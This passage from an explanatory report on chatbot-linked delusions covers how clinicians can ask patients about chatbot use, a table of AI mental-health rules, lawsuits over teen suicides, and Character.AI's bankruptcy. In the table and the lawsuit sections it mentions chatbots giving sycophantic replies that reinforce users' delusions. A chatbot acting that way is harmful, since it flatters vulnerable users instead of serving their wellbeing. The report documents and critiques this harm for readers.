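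The Danish student told hospital staff about ChatGPT, but nobody followed it up. Aquilina and colleagues suggest that clinicians ask whether a patient has discussed unusual beliefs with a chatbot and how it replied. Other useful questions are how many hours the patient spends with it, whether they use it at night, and whether it has given advice about medication or relatives. Clinicians should ask without leading the patient. "Did ChatGPT put that idea in your head?" is a suggestion, and a patient who trusts the clinician may start to remember that it did.

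A clinician could, with the patient's consent, read part of the chat log with them to see who first raised an idea. This is especially useful for a recovered memory, though a log can't show what the patient suspected before typing. Logs also contain private details about the patient and other people, so it is usually better to ask for a few relevant conversations than the whole archive. The patient should be free to refuse without losing care. None of this has been tested in a trial, but asking takes little effort.

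In a November 2025 health advisory, the American Psychological Association advised people not to use chatbots or wellness apps as a substitute for a qualified professional. The advice is sensible, but many people turn to chatbots because they can't get or afford a therapist. The association's magazine article *Understanding “AI psychosis”* (2026) reports that psychologists are also pushing for safeguards for vulnerable users.

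### What the rules require

| Rule | Stage reached | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois law on AI therapy | Took effect in August 2025 | Only licensed professionals may provide therapy. They may use AI for tasks such as paperwork, but AI may not conduct therapy or make treatment decisions. |
| California's companion chatbot law (SB 243) | Took effect on January 1, 2026 | Disclosure where people might mistake the chatbot for a human, and a procedure for suicidal users that includes referral. Known minors also get break reminders every three hours and protection from sexual content. |
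| China's rules on human-like AI | Draft published in December 2025 | A reminder after two hours of continuous use, a human to take over when a user threatens suicide, and a guardian's consent before minors use emotional companions. |
| US regulation of medical devices | Advisers to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) discussed generative AI for mental health in November 2025 | Software that a company markets as a treatment generally needs evidence that it is safe and effective. |
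| Attorneys general's letter to AI companies | Sent in December 2025; a demand, not a law | Independent testing for sycophantic and delusional replies, reporting of incidents, and notices to users who received harmful replies. |

Only the letter from state attorneys general, 42 of them according to Moore and colleagues, deals directly with delusional replies. The Illinois law and the FDA's rules depend largely on the purpose for which a company offers its product. When the FDA's advisers met, the agency had not authorised any generative AI device for mental health. Anthropic says Claude is not intended to provide therapy or diagnoses, but many people use general-purpose chatbots for support anyway. Both sets of rules could therefore restrict a tested therapy chatbot more than a general-purpose one that people use in the same way.

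California's break reminders are mandatory only for known minors, so they would not have covered Brooks. The Chinese draft also covered adults and required a human to step in, which could help in an emergency but would mean staff read very private conversations. Both rely heavily on reminders, which have the least evidence behind them.

### The lawsuits

Megan Garcia sued Character.AI and Google in 2024 after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of her case go ahead and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle with her and several other families, without resolving whether the chatbot caused a death.

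The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in August 2025. Seven more suits followed that November, including one by Brooks. OpenAI's February 2026 update reports that a California court had combined several of these cases into one proceeding and that lawyers planned to file more. Florida has also sued OpenAI, according to Axios. The family of a man who died by suicide after conversations with Gemini has sued Google, according to Tech Brew's *Google Gemini beefs up mental health support* (2026).

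These suits may force companies to disclose internal tests and complete chat logs, from which researchers could learn more than they can from what the companies have published. But complaints are one side's account, and plaintiffs have a reason to play down other causes. To hold a company responsible for a delusion, a court will usually need evidence that the chatbot contributed to it, and whether a chatbot contributed is the question researchers have found hardest to answer.

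Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, after earlier lawsuits by families, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). Bankruptcy normally pauses private suits against a company, though states can still enforce their safety laws. Two days after the filing, a group of state attorneys general told the court that any sale must address child safety and privacy, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). The attorneys general allege that the company marketed its product as harmless entertainment while knowing it was risky.

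The sale of Character.ai could include its users' conversations. *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the states want any buyer to honour users' privacy choices, and that 2.1 million American accounts belonged to people who had declared they were under 18. Chat logs could help a patient and a psychiatrist understand how a belief began, but a bankrupt company may also be able to sell them.
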